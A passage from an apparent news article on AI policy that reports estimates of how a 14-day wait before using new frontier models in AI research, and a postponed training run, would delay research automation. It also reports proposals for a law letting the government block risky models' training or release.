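The AI Futures Project's median estimate of the benefit from postponing the training run was two to three days. According to Lifland, the group expected more from another of Amodei's measures, an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model in research to improve later ones. The group estimated that keeping this up throughout a period of very rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The wait would have a larger effect because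 it applies to every new frontier model, while the training run is postponed only once. These estimates are only a loose guide to when a model might give someone serious help with a weapon, because they concern the automation of research and office work.

Amodei also asked for a law letting the government block a model's release, and even its training or use inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Johnson reports that Amodei preferred stopping the training and release of models that lack matching safeguards over capping the computing power companies use for AI research, because the first approach would give companies a reason to build safer technology. Amodei suggested that a federal AI standards centre could decide when a pause was warranted.

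That is close to what Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues had proposed in October 2023, with a government rather than a company deciding when to stop. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models but would rather cap computing for now. He expects officials and companies to argue over when to use that power, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle such disputes.
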